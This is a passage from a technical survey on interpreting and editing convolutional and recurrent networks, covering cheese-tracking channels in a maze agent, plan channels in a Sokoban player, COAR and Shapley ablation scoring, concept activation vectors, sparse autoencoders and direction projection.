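In a maze, the researcher can move the object of interest and watch which activations move with it, so this method doesn't need a segmentation network. Mini and colleagues did this with the mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The layer they examined, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They placed the cheese in different squares of the same maze, plotted the activations and picked out by eye 11 channels whose positive values followed the cheese.

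In their main test, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, where the cheese was either in the same place or in a different one. In a similar test on 30 mazes, they compared the 11 channels with 11 random ones by measuring the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every free square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
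|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones. But if the chosen channels carried only that position, the 0.88% should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than their hypothesis implied, and suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions. The average also doesn't show whether the change was spread thinly over the maze or concentrated at a few important squares.

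To redirect the mouse, they wrote a high value into one of these channels, number 55, at the position that corresponded to a target square. They scored the result with the average probability per step of the direct route:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps and π(a|s) is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action a in square s. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71.

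With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, changing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores apply to each step, so at 0.647 the mouse would follow a ten-step route without deviating 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It could still reach the target after a detour, which the score doesn't count.

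The redirection failed most often for squares far from the route between the starting point and the top-right corner. Even so, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach those squares than it was with the unedited network. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. None of the edits worked as well as placing real cheese on the target square.

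A second kind of edit changed activations across the whole layer. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference in activations. In 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. Adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner from two versions of a maze, one with a path that reached further into the corner. Adding that vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. So even when adding a vector strengthens a tendency, subtracting it may not weaken that tendency.

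In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the first. This suggests that the edit removes information about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a representation of the goal, but the preference for cheese over the corner, or the reverse, could lie in later layers that use this information.

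### Future moves in Sokoban channels

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a convolutional network that plays this game and carries activations from one move to the next. They found that these activations predicted the network's moves about 50 steps in advance and influenced those moves. They call this a plan and used probes to read it.

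A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that single channels carry the plan. The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and every channel has one value for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand:

| What the channel marks | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
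| Squares from which the player will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No pattern that the researchers could name | 21 |

They call the first 59 "path channels". A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box will later move right from that square. Many channels were offset from the board by a square or two, which the researchers had to correct. An offset of that size would have made a simple overlap score, such as the one in network dissection, unreliable.

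To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a gentler form of ablation. They zeroed only the value a channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current picture and the other channels. This removed the channel's memory but kept its activations closer to their normal range. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Since ablating 59 channels might do more damage simply because there are more of them, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. A cruder ablation, which replaced the carried-over values of all 96 channels with their means, left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore needs its memory, but this cruder test can't identify what the memory holds.

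The researchers then edited activations in 10,000 game positions to change the network's next move. Edits to the next-move channels succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, but these channels feed the output almost directly, so their high success rate doesn't mean that the network computes its route there. Edits to the box-path channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and edits to the player-path channels 53.2%. The researchers say the last figure is lower because the player-path channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

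Edits based on the earlier probes succeeded less often, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes gave weight both to channels that caused future moves and to channels that were only correlated with them. These scores are all for a single move, so they can't be compared with the maze scores, which require every step of a route to be right.

Once the researchers knew what the channels marked, they could interpret the weights between them. Some filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When a path hits a wall, negative values spread back along the path and cancel it, so another route can replace it. The researchers tested this explanation by forcing the values at a wall in one level to be positive, and the network's path then ran through the wall.

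They also made two changes to the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, the channels for "box down" and "box right" normally suppress each other until only one route remains. When the researchers set the weights between these channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. For this test they had to replace its output stage, which fits only the smaller board, with a small linear classifier. Each demonstration used a level chosen for the purpose, so it is weaker evidence about typical play than the ablations. However, the researchers found the same kinds of path-extending and suppressing weights in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

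Sokoban suits this method unusually well because each square of the board has its own position in every channel, and the researchers can compare a predicted move with the one the network later makes. A photograph has no similar record of what a channel should contain, so anyone inspecting a scene classifier has to rely more on a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

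## Scoring thousands of filters with random ablations

A ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers rank them by calculation. Switching filters off one at a time, as Bau and colleagues did in VGG-16, fails when one filter can do the work of another.

Suppose an output is 1 if at least one of two filters remains, and 0 if both are removed. Removing either filter alone doesn't change the output, so both get a score of 0, even though the output depends entirely on them.

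A better approach is to test all four combinations and fit a linear formula, b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where sᵢ is 1 if filter i survives and 0 if it doesn't. The least-squares fit has w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = 0.25.

| Surviving filters | True output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Each filter now has a score of 0.5, so the fit shows that both matter. Its predictions are still wrong in every row, and it predicts 0.25 when both filters are removed, although the true value is 0. No linear formula could get all four cases right, because the effect of removing one filter depends on whether the other is present.

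### Averaging over many subsets

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of filters, so researchers test a sample. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) does this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method switches off all the filters, then switches them back on one by one in a random order and records how much the accuracy rises each time. A filter's score is the average rise it produces over many random orders. In the two-filter example, each filter comes first in half of the orders and adds 1, and comes second in the other half and adds 0, so its score is 0.5.

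Ghorbani and Zou switch a filter off by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images. They use two shortcuts, each of which reduces the work about tenfold. They skip networks with too many filters removed to have more than negligible accuracy, and they stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100.

Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the top ten lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The scores measured each filter's contribution to overall accuracy, so the top filters were ones the whole network needs, not ones behind a particular judgement. The same procedure works with other measures. In a face-recognition network whose predictions were biased against Black women, they switched off the few filters that contributed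 most to the disparity, which reduced it without much loss of overall accuracy.

### Regressing the margin on the surviving filters

Shah and colleagues score filters for one image at a time. Their method is called COAR, short for "component attribution via regression". For a ResNet-50 it has four steps:

1. Choose a random 5% of the filters, which is 1,136, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the margin.
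3. Repeat this 100,000 times, each time with a new random subset and the other filters intact.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of surviving filters.

The fit solves

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin C_j} w_i - f(z,C_j)\Big)^2$$

where z is the image, C_j is the set of filters removed in run j, f(z, C_j) is the margin that results, and m is the number of runs. The score of filter i is w_i. A positive score means that the filter raises the margin, so removing it should lower the margin by w_i. A negative score means that removing the filter should help the correct class.

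Each filter is missing from about 5,000 of the 100,000 runs. In any one of those runs, its effect is mixed with the effects of 1,135 other missing filters, but the other filters vary from run to run, so their effects largely average out.

The share of filters to remove is a compromise. Removing 15% at random reduced the ResNets' accuracy so much that the damaged network no longer resembled the original, while removing 1% made little difference. Shah and colleagues settled on 5% for the ResNet-50 and 10% for a smaller ResNet-18, which has 2,306 filters and needed 50,000 ablations.

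The method takes a lot of compute because every ablation requires a run of the network for every image. Scoring the filters on 60 images takes six million runs. A new image needs a new set of runs, since its scores may differ. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes how to avoid these new runs for language models by fitting one formula that also predicts the effects of ablations on new examples. However, it scores parts of the input rather than parts of the network.

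### Predicting new ablations

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues drew new random subsets of filters, predicted the margin for each and compared the predictions with the true margins. They calculated the correlation for each test image and then averaged the correlations.

They compared COAR with one-at-a-time ablation and with a gradient approximation to it. The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when a weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change, from the weight's current value to zero, estimates the ablation's effect without running it. The estimate can be wrong because the rate may change as the weight moves to zero. For example, if an output is ReLU(w − 1) and w is 3, setting w to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, since ReLU can't go below zero, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 3.

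These are the average correlations in Shah and colleagues:

| Network | Share removed | COAR | One at a time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The conference version of the paper gives 0.75 for the ResNet-18. COAR did best in every case, and its lead was larger on the ResNets than on the transformer. Two older gradient methods had correlations close to zero on the ResNet-50.

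Gradient estimates can be much better at predicting single ablations. *FlyHack* (2026) tested them on a visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. It measured the true effects by replacing each of 604 connections in turn. When the gradient estimates were calculated for the same replacement values, their agreement with the true effects was 0.813 and 0.762 in two settings. When they were calculated for zeros but the actual replacement values came from a counterfactual input, the agreement was 0.279 and −0.033. Shah and colleagues calculated their gradient baseline for the same change as their ablations, so such a mismatch doesn't explain its low correlation. Their test was harder because it removed more than a thousand filters at once.

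A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear formula based on COAR's predictions accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margin. More ablations would probably not help much. On the ResNet-18, using a fifth of the ablations reduced the correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65. On the ResNet-50, 20,000 ablations were enough to beat the one-at-a-time method, which needs 22,720. Much of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the linear formula.

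### From scores to an edit

An editor wants filters that affect the target set differently from the reference set. Shah and colleagues' editing method, COAR-EDIT, computes the scores for every image in both sets and then compares them with a t-statistic:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(T)}{|T|}+\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(R)}{|R|}}}$$

Here μ_i(T) and σ_i²(T) are the mean and variance of filter i's scores on the target images, |T| is the number of target images, and R is the reference set. The editor removes the k filters with the most negative τ to raise the target margins, or the k filters with the highest τ to lower them, as when making the network forget a class.

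Consider three filters, with three images in each set:

| Filter | Target scores | Reference scores | Difference in means | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| Q | −1.5, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| R | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.4 | −6.0 |

Filter Q has a larger average effect on the target images than P, but its effect varies so much that P ranks higher. Filter R has the same τ as P, even though removing it would leave the target margins unchanged on average and lower the reference margins by 0.4. This happens because the formula measures only the difference between the two sets, so an editor who wants to leave the reference images alone has to check them separately.

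The editor also has to choose k. For the two experiments on groups of images, Shah and colleagues chose it by tracking accuracy on the worst group in a separate validation set. Scoring the filters takes few images, but choosing k this way also requires a validation set with group labels.

### What the edits achieved

The results for convolutional networks were as follows:

| Wanted change | Filters removed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
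|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 of 22,720 | The answer became correct | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy fell from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Rely less on the background in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | Worst-group accuracy rose from 64% to 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
| Rely less on gender in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | Worst-group accuracy rose from 47% to 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
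| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 of 2,306 | Accuracy with the square rose from 37% to 84% | Accuracy without it changed by at most 1% |

The pen edit also changed the margins of other images. The images that changed most contained pen-like objects, and some of their margins rose while others fell. Shah and colleagues found that they could correct each error in the ImageNet validation set with its own edit, lowering accuracy by a median of no more than 0.2%. This doesn't show that all the edits would work together in one network. Most of the filters they removed were in the last few layers.

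Making the network forget "chain-link fence" took ten images of fences and 50 random reference images. The edited network also did worse on fences in other image collections, including sketches, so the edit was not specific to the style of the original photographs. Removing 15 filters had a similar effect on "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver". The forgetting was only partial, since the network still recognised a fifth of the fences.

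In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether the person had blond hair. Few blond people in the training data are men, and the network did worst on blond men. After the edit, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84% to 90%, while ordinary test accuracy fell by 5% from 96%. The two averages moved in opposite directions because the ordinary one gives rare groups little weight. Whether the edit is an improvement depends on how much the editor values equal performance across groups.

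The blue-square experiment is the clearest case because the researchers planted the cue themselves and knew what the edit should remove. Adding the square to test images lowered the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%, and the edit recovered most of the loss. The edit also made the network's outputs for the same image with and without the square much more alike, raising their correlation from 0.41 to 0.92. Heatmaps suggested that the removed filters responded to the square. A natural cue, such as a water background, may be harder to remove because it varies more and may share filters with useful features.

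Shah and colleagues also edited a transformer version of CLIP, the model that misread objects when a written word appeared beside them. Although they chose which parts to remove using computer-generated words on a white background, removing 300 of the 82,944 parts raised accuracy on photographs with real written labels from 54% to 86%.

### Duplicates and chains

COAR's linear formula treats the effect of removing several filters as the sum of their separate effects. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a compromise to limit computation. How much this matters depends on how the filters work together and how many each ablation removes.

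If we remove each of the two filters from the start of this section with a probability of 5% instead of 50%, the best linear fit gives each filter a score of only 0.05, because the other is nearly always there to replace it. If instead the output is 1 only when both filters remain, for example because one passes its signal to the other, each gets a score of 0.95.

| When the output is 1 | Score of each at 50% | Score of each at 5% | Prediction with both removed, at 5% | Truth |
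|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one filter survives | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both filters survive | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0 |

When COAR removes the share of filters that Shah and colleagues used for the ResNet-50, it gives high scores to the links in a chain and low scores to duplicates. This improves on one-at-a-time ablation, which would give the duplicates a score of exactly zero, but an editor who removes the top few filters might still leave a working duplicate behind. Removing more filters in each run would raise the duplicates' scores, but it would also mean studying a more heavily damaged network. On the ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% of filters removed predicted the effects of small ablations better than scores fitted with 10% removed, and the reverse was true for large ablations.

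*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for duplicates directly. The researchers take a set of attention heads that a transformer uses for a task and score the other heads twice, once with this set in place and once with it removed. A head that matters much more after the removal is probably a backup. In the two-filter example, the second filter scores 0 while the first is present and 1 after the first is removed, so the two scores identify it as a backup.

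They used the AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random non-backup, to measure how well this separated known backups from other heads. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network and 0.5 for guessing. A version that scored heads only after the removal reached 0.758, so comparing the network before and after the removal was important. These results come from one transformer and one benchmark. An editor could adapt the idea to a convolutional network by applying a COAR edit and then scoring the remaining filters again, but that would double the already large amount of computation.

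Another option is to replace the linear formula. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A single tree can represent the two duplicates exactly by splitting on whether the first filter survives and, if it doesn't, on whether the second does.

Butler and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, using its accuracy on history questions as the output. The model stayed more accurate when they chose which heads to remove using the trees than when they used a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random subsets. They found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

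The trees work well only if the members of an important combination also matter individually or in smaller groups. They did poorly in simulations without this property. Scale is another obstacle, because Butler and colleagues compared the methods mainly on inputs with at most 512 parts, while a ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters. It is still unknown whether trees would improve COAR's predictions for a large convolutional network.

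*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points to a related problem in transformers. Some methods split an output into a sum of contributions from the parts without removing any of them. When a part is removed, others often compensate, so its contribution can overstate the effect of removing it. The paper therefore pairs such sums with interventions. COAR has an advantage here because its scores come from ablations, so the data already include any compensation.

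### What zeroing adds to a score

Setting a filter's weights to zero can leave its channel with a constant signal after batch normalisation. Part of the filter's COAR score may therefore reflect how that signal disrupts later layers.

Shah and colleagues checked this on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by halving the activations of the chosen filters instead of zeroing their weights. The new scores were similar to the original ones and could predict the effect of zeroing. The average correlation between predicted and true margins was above 0.75 for most shares of filters between 1% and 40%. This suggests that the scores don't depend heavily on the size of the change. But halving an activation still moves it towards zero, so the check doesn't show whether replacing it with a mean, or with the activation from another image, would produce the same ranking.

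Removing part of a trained network can also give a misleading measure of how much the network needed that part. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared two ways of measuring the contribution of convolutional blocks in a network that labels positions in a sequence. On simulated genetic data, removing the blocks from a trained network lowered its accuracy by 0.3511, while training the same network without them from the start lowered it by 0.0423, about an eighth as much. The blocks contained normalisation steps that carried information across the whole sequence, and a network trained without the blocks learned to get most of that information from its other normalisation steps.

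An editor who plans to remove filters from a finished network needs the first of the two measurements, because the network will not have a chance to adapt. But a large drop after removal doesn't mean that no other part of the network could learn to do what those filters did, so if the network is retrained after an edit, other filters might learn the unwanted judgement again.

### Other sets that would work

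The edits show that removing certain small sets of filters is enough to change a judgement, but other sets may work too. Suppose one filter detects the blue square, a second passes the signal on and a third turns it into evidence for "airplane". Removing any one of them would stop the signal, so all three would get high scores. An edit that removed all three would work, but so would three separate edits that each removed a different one.

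Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining only the last layer also greatly improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. That repair changes no convolutional filters, whereas COAR-EDIT removes 210 of them and leaves the last layer unchanged. Both repairs reduce the same reliance on the background, so neither can establish where in the network that reliance is located.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes a single weight to counter a spurious cue and reports results at least comparable to other methods. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits weights to repair planted triggers, using a few cleaned images.

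Shah and colleagues expect that simply removing filters is not the most effective way to change a network, and they suggest combining the scores with finer adjustments to the weights. The scores also show why removal can be too crude. For some filters in the ResNet-50, the images with the highest scores had an obvious common subject, such as purple flowers or watch faces. For others, the images had little in common, so removing one of those filters to change a judgement about one kind of image would risk changing judgements about the others.

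## Finding directions spread over many channels

Some filters may respond to unrelated images because the network stores each feature along a direction that combines many channels. Randomly rotating AlexNet's channels showed that an arbitrary direction is no easier to interpret than a channel, so someone editing the network has to find the particular direction that carries the feature.

### What zeroing a channel does to a direction

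Suppose a layer has two channels. A car in the picture adds (0.8, 0.6) to their activations and a dog adds (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles. A later layer can measure how much "car" is in an activation vector h by taking its dot product with the car vector v = (0.8, 0.6), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. For a picture of a car, the car reading is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 and the dog reading, taken the same way with the dog vector, is 0.

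Zeroing channel 1 changes the car's activations to (0, 0.6). This lowers the car reading to 0.36 and, as in the earlier example of snow and water, creates a false reading for the other feature. The alternative is to project out the car direction, which means subtracting exactly as much of it as the activations contain:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The direction to remove is v, scaled to length 1. For a picture with a car and a dog, h is (0.2, 1.4) and h · v is 1. Removing v gives h' = (−0.6, 0.8), which represents only the dog.

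| Edit | Car reading left, car picture | Dog reading left, dog picture | False dog reading, car picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero channel 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.48 |
| Zero channel 2 | 64% | 36% | −0.48 |
| Project out the car direction | 0% | 100% | 0 |

### More features than channels

Two channels have room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can fit a third feature by spacing all three at 120 degrees, for example with car at (1, 0), dog at (−0.5, 0.87) and ship at (−0.5, −0.87). Representing more features than there are channels in this way is called superposition. When one feature is present, the other two each read −0.5. A ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so the arrangement works well as long as only one feature is present at a time.

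However, it makes a clean edit impossible. Projecting out the car direction changes the dog's activations to (0, 0.87), and the dog reading falls to 75%, as does the ship reading for a ship. In general, projecting out one direction leaves 1 − c² of the reading for another, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is worse when features occur together. A dog and a ship in one picture add up to (−1, 0), which lies entirely along the car direction, so projecting out that direction removes both.

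In a layer with hundreds of channels, each feature can lose much less. If c is 0.1, 99% of the other feature remains. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

Olah and colleagues found a feature spread over several channels in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. One channel in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car channel, because the weights spread the feature over several channels that mainly detect parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves channels, since a later layer can still tell dogs from cars if the two rarely appear together. An editor could remove the car feature from the first of these layers by switching off one channel,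 but in the second would have to remove a direction that spans several channels.

A polysemantic channel responds to unrelated things. For example, one channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it strongly contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a feature common to all three.

### How many channels a concept takes

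Individual examples don't show how common such spreading is. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much a combination of channels improves on the best single channel. They used mainly AlexNet and the images from the original network dissection paper. For each concept, they marked the positions of each channel's top 0.5% of activations, then learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the marks reproduced the concept's outline as closely as possible. In a second test, they predicted only whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

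In the outlining test, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. In the second test, the share was between 85% and 90% in every layer. Most of the exceptions involved very small objects or too few training images, so they don't show that those concepts have a channel of their own. Of the 133 exceptions in the last convolutional layer in the second test, 103 were concepts that appeared in at most 20 images.

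Combining channels helped most in networks trained without labels, where it improved results five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that networks trained without labels spread these concepts across more channels.

They also repeated the tests using only the highest-weighted of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Performance at outlining concepts peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at predicting whether a concept was present levelled off at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. A typical concept therefore involves a sizeable minority of the layer. Bau and colleagues needed 20 channels to disable a scene class in VGG-16, which is of the same order.

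Concepts also shared channels. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each. One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows alike.

Directions can also overlap. The weight vectors for "dog" and "cat" in the outlining test had a cosine of 0.81, so by the formula above, projecting out the "dog" vector would leave only 34% of the "cat" vector. This figure is only a rough guide to what an edit would do, because the best weights for recognising a concept can differ from the way the concept changes the activations.

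### Two vectors for one concept

A concept activation vector is a direction that represents a named concept in one layer. The usual way to find one is to train a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for images with the concept from those for images without it, then use the classifier's weights as the vector. The other simple method subtracts the average activations for images without the concept from the average for images with it.

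The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose that some pictures contain a printed timestamp, and that a layer's two channels hold

$$h = (t + b,\; b)$$

where t is 1 if there is a timestamp and 0 otherwise, and b is the brightness of the picture. The timestamp changes the activations by (1, 0), and this is also the difference of the averages if brightness is the same on average in both sets. But the first channel alone is a poor detector, because a bright picture without a timestamp can activate it just as strongly. A classifier does better by subtracting the second channel from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves t. Its weights are (1, −1), at an angle of 45 degrees to the change that the timestamp causes.

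Projecting out (1, −1) leaves the activations at (b + t/2, b + t/2). The timestamp still affects both channels, where it has the same effect on later layers as extra brightness. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, b), which removes the timestamp completely. But it also deletes the brightness signal in the first channel, which will affect any later filter that needs both channels.

The choice also matters for testing whether a network relies on a concept. A common test, TCAV, reports the share of images with the concept for which the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly along the concept vector. If the class score in the example is the sum of the two channels, a timestamp raises it by 1. Moving along the classifier's weights, (1, −1), doesn't change the sum, so TCAV would miss the network's reliance on timestamps if it used those weights as the concept vector.

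Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of vector in real networks. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another collection. A third dataset contained computer-generated birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. Because they could produce every image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept changed the activations and calculate the cosine between that change and each vector.

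The difference of averages was closer to the true change than the classifier's weight vector was, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The classifier's weight vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Scaling the channels to a common range before training brought the weight vector closer to the true change, but the difference of averages was still closer. Among the channels with the largest weights for the timestamp, those from the difference of averages responded to timestamps, while some of those from the classifier responded to other things.

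The ranking follows partly from how the test is defined. If an experimenter adds a concept to pictures at random, the difference of averages should approach the average change, which is very nearly what the test measures. The more informative result is that the usual method can be far off even for a concept as simple as a timestamp.

The difference of averages has its own weakness with natural images, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. If the pictures with timestamps in the example were also brighter by 1 on average, the difference would be (2, 1), and removing it would remove some genuine brightness. The classifier's weights would still be (1, −1). Paired images, such as the two mazes behind Mini and colleagues' cheese vector, avoid this problem.

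As with any probe, finding either kind of vector doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods need a named concept and example images. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without either. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

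Here x is the activation vector at one position in the image, b is a constant vector, d_i is a direction and f_i(x) is the amount of that direction present, which can't be negative. Training usually minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the amounts.

The penalty is meant to make the autoencoder find the network's own features. In the example with three features at 120 degrees, a dog gives (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the dog direction on its list can rebuild this with an amount of 1, while one with only the directions of the two channels, in both signs, needs amounts that add up to 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The dog direction therefore gives a lower penalty if dogs usually appear without the other features. If dogs and ships always appeared together, a single direction for the pair would give a lower penalty than separate directions, and the autoencoder might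 never separate them.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on five early layers of the network in which Olah and colleagues had found the spread-out car feature. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had channels. Training used five billion activation vectors and favoured positions with strong activations, because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce weak ones.

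Earlier work had described a family of channels in InceptionV1 that each detect curves at a different orientation, but some orientations had no channel. Gorton tested how the autoencoder's directions responded to artificial curves at many angles and found several that detected curves at the missing orientations. The network detected these curves, but no single channel did, so a search through channels would have missed these detectors.

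Other directions split up polysemantic channels. One channel responded to curves in two very different orientations and contributed mainly to three directions: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The combined direction became weaker and the separate ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

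Gorton presents these results as a very early report based on examples, without a systematic test of how typical they are. The work describes features but includes no edits that would show whether the network's answers depend on the new directions. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) provides similar evidence by another method. It groups the images that activate a channel most strongly and finds a direction for each group. The activations in a group lay closer to the group's direction than to the channel's, which is perhaps unsurprising because the groups are formed from those same activations.

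A search can also be too narrow if it covers only one branch of a layer, because a feature can be spread across several. Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained the autoencoders on a single branch, expecting each feature to stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. In a later autoencoder trained on a whole layer, many features were spread across branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of superposition across layers. If a feature is spread over several layers, removing its direction from one of them may leave part of it in place.

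The three methods thus need different things and fail in different ways:

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Images with and without the concept | A weighted sum of channels separates the two sets | The weights also cancel unrelated features |
| Difference of averages | The same images | The two sets differ on average only in the concept | The vector includes whatever tends to accompany the concept |
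| Sparse autoencoder | A very large number of activations, without labels | Few features are present at any one position | The features depend on the penalty, and a person still has to interpret them |

### Removing a direction from the network

An editor can apply the projection to the activations each time the network runs, or build it into the next layer's weights. Suppose a filter in the next layer has weights w = (2, 1) for the two channels, and the direction to remove is v = (0.8, 0.6). Then w · v is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2v from the weights gives (0.24, −0.32). The new filter gives 0 for v and the same result as before for any direction at right angles to v.

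Plain projection can cause the same trouble as zeroing a channel that is never near zero. Say that pictures without a source tag have an amount of about 2 along the tag direction, and pictures with a tag have about 5. Projection changes both to 0. P-ClArC, a method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, changes both to 2 instead:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + (z \cdot v)\,v$$

where z is the average activation vector of the clean images. This too fits into the next layer, since the added term is the same for every image and only changes the filter's bias. With the weights above, the bias would rise by 2.2 × 2 = 4.4.

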